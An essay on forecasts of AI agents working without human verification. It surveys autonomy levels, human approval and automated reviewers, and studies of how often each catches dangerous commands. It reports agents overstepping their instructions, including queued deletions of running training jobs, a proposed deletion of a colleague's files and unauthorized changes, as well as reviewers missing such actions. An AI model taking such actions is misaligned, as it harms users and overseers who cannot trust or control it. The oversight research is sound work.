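# Forecasting when AI agents will work without human verification, and checking whether it has happened

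## What the forecasts claim, and what agent and autonomy mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by using tools, for example to run code or send messages. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Since early 2025, people who build agents or follow the field have publicly forecast when agents will do real work on their own. Two slogans, "the year of agents" (originally 2025) and "the decade of agents", represent the range of these forecasts. The slogans concern different things, although they sound like fast and slow versions of one prediction, and neither settles whether a person will still be checking the work.

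### The year and the decade

The slogan "year of AI agents" grew out of a fairly careful forecast, which lost its "may" and "first" in less than three weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on January 6, 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and change what companies produce, a passage reprinted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*. Two weeks later at Davos, Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, predicted that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations. The phrase "year of AI agents" came from Axios' headline on his remarks, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). According to TMTPost's *2025 Will Be the Year of AI Agents, Says OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman used the phrase himself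 that week, just after the company launched Operator, an agent that controls a computer much as a person does.

Not everyone in the industry agreed. In a 2025 talk that AI Engineer summarised, the conference host known as Swyx listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the slogan's advocates and warned that people making predictions often confuse what they want with what will happen. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) records that Sonya Huang, of the venture capital firm, declared 2026 the year of agents in April of that year. By then the writer Cal Newport had already judged the 2025 prediction wrong in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*.

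Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder and a former head of AI at Tesla, used the slower slogan "decade of agents". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he meant it as a correction because he thought the industry was over-predicting.

Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as "an employee or an intern that you would hire to work with you" and asking why you don't give it that person's work today. His answer was that agents "just don't work". They weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input besides text, and couldn't use a computer properly. They also had no continual learning, so you couldn't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He estimated that fixing all this would take about ten years. When Patel asked why ten and not one or fifty, Karpathy said the number was an intuition from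 some 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out well or badly. He thought the problems were solvable but hard, and "it just feels like a decade to me". Fortune (2025) reported that he described his timeline as "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

Karpathy made two claims in that interview, within a minute or so of each other. The first was that people will spend a decade working with agents while the agents improve, which hardly anyone would dispute. The second was that an agent fit to hire is about a decade away. He also said that he used Claude and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, every day and found them extremely impressive. Only the second claim conflicts with the "year of agents" claim, and only if both sides mean the same thing by "agent".

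### What counts as an agent

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he wrote about Karpathy's interview. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), he explained that their views clashed because Karpathy was using a different definition of agents. Willison agreed that agents that replace a human and learn on the job were definitely not arriving in 2025, but he said coding agents that are very good at running tools were "here already".

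Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. In September 2025, in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, he settled on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line, and replies with a request to use one of them. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then chooses its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal or meets some other stopping condition.

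An agent in Willison's sense can run with or without human supervision. Its harness can pause before every request until someone clicks "allow", or it can run all night unattended.

Other definitions make independence part of being an agent. In press material for an October 2025 event, OpenAI described an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under this definition, a year of agents means a year of unattended work, and a program that asks permission at each step barely qualifies. Anthropic's usage is closer to Willison's. At the company's developer conference in May 2025, employee Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

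The disagreement over what "agent" means is older than language models. Willison's September post quotes a 1994 paper in which Michael Wooldridge repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition in September 2026. They point out that people use the word for a system that calls a tool, a system that pursues a multi-step objective by itself, and a system that adapts its behaviour over time.

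Forecasts of when agents will arrive depend heavily on what "agent" means, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) shows in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thought the claim that agents had arrived in 2025 was premature. It was defensible for coding, but more confusing than helpful even there. He also called a decade "an eternity", and could make sense of Karpathy's figure only if Karpathy meant something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system able to do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Under that definition, a decade is slow but no longer strange. Three well-informed people looking at the same products in the same month could therefore say that agents had arrived, were about a year away, or were ten years away, while largely agreeing about what the products could do.

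The thin definition of "agent", a system that uses tools to act in pursuit of a goal, is better for forecasting because evidence can then show whether such a system works unsupervised. If the definition also required independence, the release of any agent would make the forecast partly true by definition.

### What Karpathy took back

Karpathy soon began to describe agents very differently. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reported a January post in which he said that he did about 80 percent of his coding by hand in November 2025 and left 20 percent to agents, and that the proportions swapped in December. In February 2026 he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, that with some caveats, coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said the newer models produced better code and persisted at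 long tasks without losing track of what they were doing. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* described his example of a video analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He typed the task in plain English, and the agent built the dashboard in 30 minutes, solving the problems it ran into.

Karpathy took back his judgement on coding agents, but he does not appear to have withdrawn or reaffirmed his ten-year estimate, which was about an agent one could hire in place of a person. In October he had found coding agents of little use in building nanochat, a small ChatGPT-like system, because they kept misreading code that departed from the usual patterns. Many people took his change of mind for a full retreat, and Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, overstates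 it by saying that Karpathy "completely reversed his view" within two months. Karpathy had already changed his mind about coding by the time he joined Anthropic in May 2026, a move reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), so the new job does not explain the change.

Karpathy's enthusiastic posts also call for supervision. In January he wrote that anyone using the models on code that matters should "watch them like a hawk", because their errors had become subtle and they build on wrong assumptions without checking. In February he called for human direction, judgement and oversight. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a talk he published in April, contains a good example of the problem. He had a language model clean up the transcript, so the wording may not be exactly his. His app MenuGen lets people sign in with a Google account and buy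 credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent wrote code that matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and receive nothing. The code looks plausible, and it takes someone who understands the product to see that the design is wrong.

In the same talk, Karpathy said that "the agents are like interns". An intern was half of his October hiring test, so by his own description agents may already be partway to passing it. But someone reads an intern's work before it goes out, so an agent could pass the test and still have a person checking everything it does. Taken literally, the decade of agents is a forecast of competence. A forecast of autonomy, meaning work without human verification, goes further.

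### Autonomy as a choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most useful account of autonomy. It defines autonomy as how far an agent's developers have built it to run without its user taking part, and grades it by the role left to the user. The descriptions of control in the table below follow the paper's, but the family trip is an added example.

| Level | The user's role | What control the user has | Booking a family trip |
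|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan and the decisions; the agent helps on request | The traveller searches for trains and asks the agent to summarise a hotel's reviews |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time | The agent compares trains while the traveller picks the hotel, and both edit one itinerary |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; cannot take over directly | The agent plans the trip, asks whether an early start is acceptable, and revises |
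| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off | The agent chooses everything and stops at the payment page for a yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | Can read a log and press an emergency off-switch | The agent books and pays, and the tickets turn up in the traveller's inbox |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level and vary only the arrangement with the user. The line between levels 3 and 4 needs the most care. Before writing the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent has already picked a casual bullet-point format and asks only for confirmation. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, whose launch prompted Brockman's declaration,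 at level 2.

They argue that, with everything else held fixed, autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, which is what an agent can do in tests, regardless of what people permit it to do in use. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, while a weak agent can have high autonomy if its job is simple and well defined. Their example of the latter is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running in the background of an application and working through large volumes of sums without supervision.

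They acknowledge that the separation is incomplete. Capability clearly influences how much autonomy is sensible, since small errors compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. Their own proposal for measuring autonomy also mixes the two. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator allows approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until the agent succeeds. The result is the least help with which the agent can do the job. A forecast about use needs to account for how much autonomy a bank or a hospital has actually given the agent, which this procedure doesn't measure.

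Every item on Karpathy's October list is a capability for researchers to build. Forecasting when people will stop checking agents' work is different, because people could have all of those capabilities and still choose to check, or could stop checking long before the agents are reliable enough. Willison calls agents that replace human staff "science fiction" because only a person can take responsibility for a decision. Someone persuaded by that would want a human signature on the work however good the agent became. This seems a strong reason to keep a responsible person somewhere in an organisation, but a weaker reason for that person to check every action, since managers already answer for plenty of work they never see.

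Feng and colleagues' levels describe how involved the user is while the agent works, so a human may still verify a level 5 agent's output afterward. In their example, the fully autonomous level 5 agent ends by handing over a finished report, which the user could read before anyone relies on it. Agents also act without verification well below level 5. Without telling the approver, the level 4 agent chooses its own datasets and skips articles it cannot open. The user may even approve actions without checking them, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at that level. Their "user" can also be another AI system, so an agent's actions could all be approved without any human involved.

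### Spam filters and trading algorithms

Software has been acting without a human check for decades, so a forecast that claimed only this would already have come true. A spam filter decides what happens to a message before anyone has seen it, and trading algorithms place orders faster than a person could read them. Both are agents under the broad textbook definition that Feng and colleagues cite from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Both would also sit near the top of the autonomy scale.

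People checked those systems beforehand. Lassiter and Bent describe an older family of agents, called reactive agents, which follow condition-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". Such an agent copes only with situations its designers fully considered in advance. This is a serious limitation but also a kind of safeguard, because a person can read the rules before switching the agent on. Modern spam filters are looser, since they learn their rules from examples, but they can only send a message to the inbox or the junk folder, and the owner can retrieve it from there. Trading algorithms can lose a great deal of money, but their actions are also narrow, and a firm can set limits on them.

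Karpathy said in his April talk that traditional software automates what people can specify, while language models automate what can be verified, meaning that an automatic signal, such as a software test that passes or fails, can check the result during training without a person. An agent built on a language model accepts an instruction that nobody anticipated and puts together a series of steps that nobody wrote down. Its developers can test only a sample of what it might do before release, and a later action may resemble nothing in that sample. If people stop checking a rule-based program's actions as it runs, the earlier check on its rules still applies, but for an agent, the check at the moment of action may be the only one that ever covers that particular action. Earlier automation left fixed choices unchecked, and forecasts about agents predict that people will leave open-ended choices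 unchecked too.

The boundary of what counts as an agent is blurry. Some definitions include a language model that sorts invoices into four categories, which is hardly more worrying than a spam filter. Businesses could run millions of these without human checks, and someone could count them and claim that the forecast had come true. Any count therefore has to state how much the agents are free to decide.

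### The parts that need exact meanings

The forecast worth testing is therefore that agents with open-ended tasks will do real work in many places without human verification. "Agent" and "autonomy" now have workable definitions, but "real work", "many places" and "without human verification" still need them.

"No human verification" is the hardest to define. Human verification means that a person examines an agent's action or output before it takes effect, with the power to stop or correct it. This includes both approving a single command and reading a finished piece of code before adopting it, though the two take very different amounts of work. It excludes reading a log the next morning. A company that stops approving individual commands but still reads the finished code has given its agent more autonomy without ending human verification. Karpathy's description of his own job in February,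 giving agents tasks in English and "reviewing their work in parallel", roughly fits this arrangement.

Deployment means using an agent for real work, where its actions affect people who did not build it. Altman's "join the workforce" plainly means deployment. A launch event doesn't qualify, and a weekend-project dashboard that only its owner will open is at best a marginal case.

Slogans about a "year of agents" leave out how many firms must trust an agent to work alone. It could be one firm or most firms, and the two readings require different evidence. The choice of denominator can also decide the result. In October 2026 Karpathy guessed, very roughly, that 20 million people out of a world population of some 8 billion use the leading models for complex projects, 凤凰网 reported. That is a quarter of one percent of humanity, but it may well be a large share of professional software developers.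 The guess counts users whether or not they check the models' output.

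## Human verification: which checks count, and which catch errors

A person can check an agent's work before it starts, at each step, or once it is finished. People who forecast unsupervised agents rarely say which of these checks they expect to disappear. Experiments from 2026 also give good reason to doubt that a human check catches errors.

### Six kinds of check

In action approval, the agent pauses before a single step, such as deleting a file, and waits for a person to allow it. In plan approval, which comes earlier, the agent describes its plan and a person accepts it or sends it back. In output review, a person reads the finished work before anyone relies on it. For software, this usually means reading a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse.

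A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, but often sees a step only after it has run. Someone can instead examine a sample of results after they have taken effect, as in an audit. The last kind of check needs no person at the time, because an automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, allows or blocks the agent's actions.

"No human verification" can mean loosely that nobody has to pay attention to the agent while it works, or strictly that nobody examines its plan, actions or output before they take effect.

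| Check | What a person examines | Can it remain on the loose reading? | On the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action approval | One step, before it runs | No | No |
| Plan approval | The intended steps, before work starts | Yes | No |
| Output review | The finished work, before anyone adopts it | Yes | No |
| Watching with the power to interrupt | Steps as they happen | No | No |
| Sampling afterwards | Some results, after they take effect | Yes | Yes |
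| Automated reviewer | Nothing; software examines the actions | Yes | Yes |

The strict reading follows from the definition of human verification given earlier, but plan approval is the doubtful case. A manager who agrees a plan with an employee hasn't checked the employee's work, and an agent can depart from its plan. Still, the person approving the plan has examined something the agent produced and could have stopped the agent there. If a firm samples its agents' letters, reading one in ten before posting them, only the letters it reads count as verified.

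Developers use these checks very unevenly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers talked most about reviewing finished code. They also worked on agreeing plans and setting limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never sought out its reasoning, perhaps partly because they gave their agents small, quick tasks. The interviews date from July and August 2025, so they describe an earlier generation of agents. Similar habits appear in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where several software practitioners admitted to skipping or giving up on the reasoning their agents displayed. One of them thought that following it too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of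 AI".

### Nominal and effective checks

A check is nominal if it is a step that someone completes, and effective if it stops bad actions or bad work. A person who clicks "allow" completes the step even if they haven't read the command.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems, one that refers five actions a day to its human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is tired and clicking by habit, so a malicious action late in the queue gets through, even though this system looks more cautious. Even alert reviewers don't fully agree on what they should stop. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

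Approval rates are a poor guide to whether a check is effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and treats the figure as a sign that many click by reflex. That may be true, but a perfect approver would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, though it processes every one. Telling a careful approver from a careless one requires testing them with a command that should be refused.

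### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on a coding project in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

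Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
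| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone and 76 points more than the person alone. People also did worse than usual on the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They caught 6 of them, but would have caught about 16 at their usual rate of 13.6%.

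This sum assumes that people behave the same way with a reviewer in place, which they might not. They may read each case properly if they see only a handful of doubtful ones, or stop reading altogether if they trust the software.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, because even fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. Some testers may not have understood the command, and none had anything to lose if the project broke.

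That last point seriously limits the experiment, because a developer whose own database is at stake might look harder. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result to justify making automatic review the default. By mid-November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The commands were clearly dangerous, and software probably does better on those than on borderline cases. The 89% also doesn't account for false alarms, so a useless reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

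In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Anthropic also has some evidence from people working on their own projects. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and not explicitly requested by the user, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

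The experiment is good evidence that routine action approval, as people practise it, is a weak check. It doesn't cover a person who approves only three consequential actions a week, or the review of plans or finished work.

### Plans and finished work

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of single actions. They see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they still have the goal in mind, whereas a command may be one cryptic line among hundreds. So users pay more attention to plans. It is less clear how many errors they catch, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind, and Anthropic did not test error detection by planting bad plans.

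*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch errors in an agent's finished work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

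In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did something beyond the required check, so laziness doesn't explain this. But participants examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some people reran the supplied example, which would show nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero.

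Skill and time both mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants spent almost 11 minutes on the cases they got right and under 6 on the ones they missed. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first solutions had done. These were small exercises with little at stake, and the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate for output review. The study does show that a conscientious person can complete a review, feel sure of it, and miss the fault.

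The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts that would produce this kind of miss. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. A record of approvals would not distinguish between two of the developers, who each read and approved every line. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after judging that the lines "looked legit". The other wanted to know what each line did, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on it.

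### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an overseer needs attention, a grasp of what the agent is doing, and enough skill in the task to recognise a mistake, and that people maintain these abilities by doing the work. When an agent does the work instead, overseers spend long stretches approving things that are nearly always fine, and their abilities fade. They are then least prepared for the rare failure they are there to catch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

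They add a step specific to AI. Developers train and evaluate models partly on whether people approve of the results. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which make the next overseer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they come up, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since a person needs the energy and skill to use an explanation.

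The short-term half of this argument is well supported. Anthropic's testers deteriorated within a single session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is only suggestive. The long-term half, that months of overseeing agents erode skill, rests mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and of AI use in general. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing defects. This is weak evidence against the long-term claim, because the study compared different people at one point in time rather than following the same people over months.

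As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether the overseer finds them. This would also help to settle the question, because an organisation could measure how effective its verification is. A falling detection rate would be a reason to rotate or retrain overseers.

### What automated reviewers miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a separate model to review an agent's riskier actions. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the material the agent has read, which could contain a prompt injection. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. When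 the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.

In Anthropic's tests, this version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, and Anthropic counts those blocks as false alarms. It let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught at least some of them in time. Anthropic says switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

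An outside test had much worse results than the 1,053-tester experiment. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how automated reviewers in three coding agents handled attempts to make unauthorized changes during routine maintenance tasks. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 such attempts in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. The researchers could not show from these results that the reviewers distinguished permitted actions from unauthorized ones at all.

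Reviewers caught 89% in one study and 7% to 46% in the other, largely because of differences in what they could know. In one task from the second study, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer agrees. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again, the share that got through fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Using a stronger reviewing model brought no real improvement. The benchmark uses ambiguous requests on purpose, so its miss rates don't represent ordinary work.

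This is the best case for keeping a human check, because the user who made the request knows whose files they are. However, the researchers did not show people the same actions, and knowing the rule helps only if the person reads the command. Writing the limits into the request looks more reliable than either check. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

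Neither a person nor an automated reviewer can spot some dangers by reading a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which Claude Code's reviewer allowed the exact command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. A person reading those commands would have had no reason to object either. A trial run in an isolated copy, followed by a report of what had changed, exposed the damage.

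Software can review finished work too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI code reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged. The paper cites the missed fifth as evidence that people are still needed. But the AI also found 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after the merge, which had got past whatever checks came before it. Human reviewers do more than find bugs. For example, they ask whether anyone understands the change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions people made and 16.6% of those from AI agents.

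### Whether an automated reviewer makes the forecast true

Here is the argument that the forecast of agents working without human verification has come true if software takes over the approving.

1. An agent works without human verification when no person examines its actions or output before they take effect.
2. An automated reviewer is not a person.
3. Where an automated reviewer has replaced action approval, no person examines the agent's actions.
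4. No person examines the output before it takes effect either.
5. So the agent works without human verification, and if enough agents work this way, the forecast is true.

The forecast is about autonomy, so the first premise stands even if an agent needs a second model to restrain it. A factory that inspects its parts by machine has no human inspectors, however many faulty parts it makes. Someone may object that forecasters had in mind agents good enough to need no checking. That is a fair point about competence, and it means the result should not be cited as proof that the agents are reliable.

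The second premise is literally true, but people do write the reviewer's rules and choose which systems it should trust, so some human judgement went in beforehand, as with a spam filter. People who write a general rule against deleting shared data have still not examined this deletion, and the reviewer has to interpret the rule in situations they never saw.

The third premise has exceptions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, where the agent needs no permission, and 720 went to the automated reviewer. The reviewer refused seven, and three of those ended with a question to the user. The premise therefore holds for nearly every action but not for every session, so counting sessions could give a different answer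 from counting actions.

Even if most people approved actions without reading them before the switch, it seems better to count that nominal check as human verification and to report separately how many errors it catches. Otherwise the forecast could come true just because users stopped paying attention. This departs from the letter of the definition, since a person who doesn't read a command hasn't examined it. But an outsider can't see who read what, and 143 of Anthropic's testers did stop the dangerous command.

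The argument most often fails at the fourth premise, because people who have stopped approving actions may still read the result. It is hard to establish how often they do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular open-source projects. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and in 59% of those the only reviewers were other agents. That leaves about 5,350 with a recorded human review, or 16% of the total. Humans probably read more than that, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

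### An agent that works all night

Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight under Claude Code's automated reviewer, and that the agents have finished pull requests ready for review by morning. Nobody approves anything during the night, so on the loose reading, the agents work without human verification.

On the strict reading, the code is still subject to human verification, because nothing that others rely on changes until someone has read and merged it. How much that protects the company depends on how well the person who reads the code in the morning catches errors. A night's work may be far longer than the exercises in *Looks Fine to Me*, and the reader wrote none of it.

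The agent may also do things overnight that take effect immediately. In one of Anthropic's long sessions, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automated reviewer stopped it. Otherwise, a person reviewing the code the next morning would have been too late to prevent the damage. Actions like these have no human verification on either reading, even though a person reviews the code.

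Whether the strict forecast is true therefore depends on what the agent can access. If it works in a sealed copy of the project and can only propose changes, the morning review covers everything that matters, and the strict forecast is false for this agent. If it can also send messages, spend money or delete shared data, the strict forecast is already true for those actions but false for the code. If the company later lets an AI reviewer merge the code, the forecast would be true for the code too.

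## Deployment: how a shipping product differs from a demonstration

Whether anyone checks an agent's work matters to the forecast only if the work is real, and news about agents often leaves that unclear. A headline that AI "can now" do some job may refer to a filmed demonstration, a test score or a product launch. In self-driving cars and customer service, where machines have long dealt directly with the public, good demonstrations came years before dependable use, and companies had to pull back along the way.

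### From a showing to dependable use

An agent on its way to dependable use passes through roughly these stages, though it can skip one or fall back.

| Stage | Evidence that marks it | What people may mistake it for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The agent completed a task its makers chose, at least once | A working product |
| Benchmark result | A success rate on a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring | Ability to do the job that the tasks resemble |
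| Pilot | Results from a customer's own work, for a limited time, usually with staff watching | Adoption by that customer |
| Product on sale | A price, and terms under which strangers can use it | Widespread use |
| Default setting | Users get the behaviour unless they switch it off | A choice those users made |
| Sustained use | The same customers still rely on it months later, with counts of work and failures | Work that nobody checks |
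| Accepted liability | A contract, an insurance policy or a ruling under which a named party pays for errors | Proof that errors are rare |

Announcements that make a deployment seem to be at a later stage than it is usually do so by omission. A bank can truthfully announce that it "is using" an agent when one department is six weeks into a pilot and a clerk reads every reply. A product's name can have the same effect. Tesla sold a package called Full Self-Driving for years while requiring the driver to watch the road. OpenAI's Operator, the launch behind Brockman's "year of AI agents", was a research preview for the company's highest-paying subscribers, so it had barely reached the fourth stage. Claude Code's automated reviewer has reached the fifth. A default spreads a behaviour quickly, but many users never chose it, so the number of users is weak evidence of trust.

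### The arithmetic of reliability

If a task takes *n* steps that must all go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone watching a single successful run can't tell whether an agent gets each step right 99% or 99.9% of the time, yet on a 100-step task the first agent fails nearly two times in three and the second about one time in ten. The makers can give the wrong impression without cheating. If they film the weaker agent five times, they have a 90% chance of at least one successful run, and they will naturally show that one.

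Letting visitors try the agent themselves gives better evidence, but still weak evidence unless they run it many times. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Establishing 99% reliability at that level takes about 300 runs without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000, numbers that hardly any demonstration approaches.

The table's success rates are too low for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. When a program crashes, a coding agent reads the error message and tries again. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. This is probably one reason agents became useful in software first, since a failing test shows where the mistake is. Repair doesn't help with errors that produce no signal, such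 as when an agent matched MenuGen's customers by email address and nothing crashed.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Much of Karpathy's caution comes from the five years he led self-driving work at Tesla. He told Patel that getting from a demonstration to a product is "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and one that works 99.9% of the time has its third. Each nine takes the same amount of work as the one before, and the Tesla team got through two or three in those five years.

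On this account, a system at 90% is only a quarter of the way to 99.99%, even though it looks nearly finished. Taken literally, Karpathy's recollection implies that Tesla needed 20 to 30 months per nine. At that pace, an agent that started at 90% would take five to seven and a half years to reach 99.99%, which is not far from his estimate of a decade.

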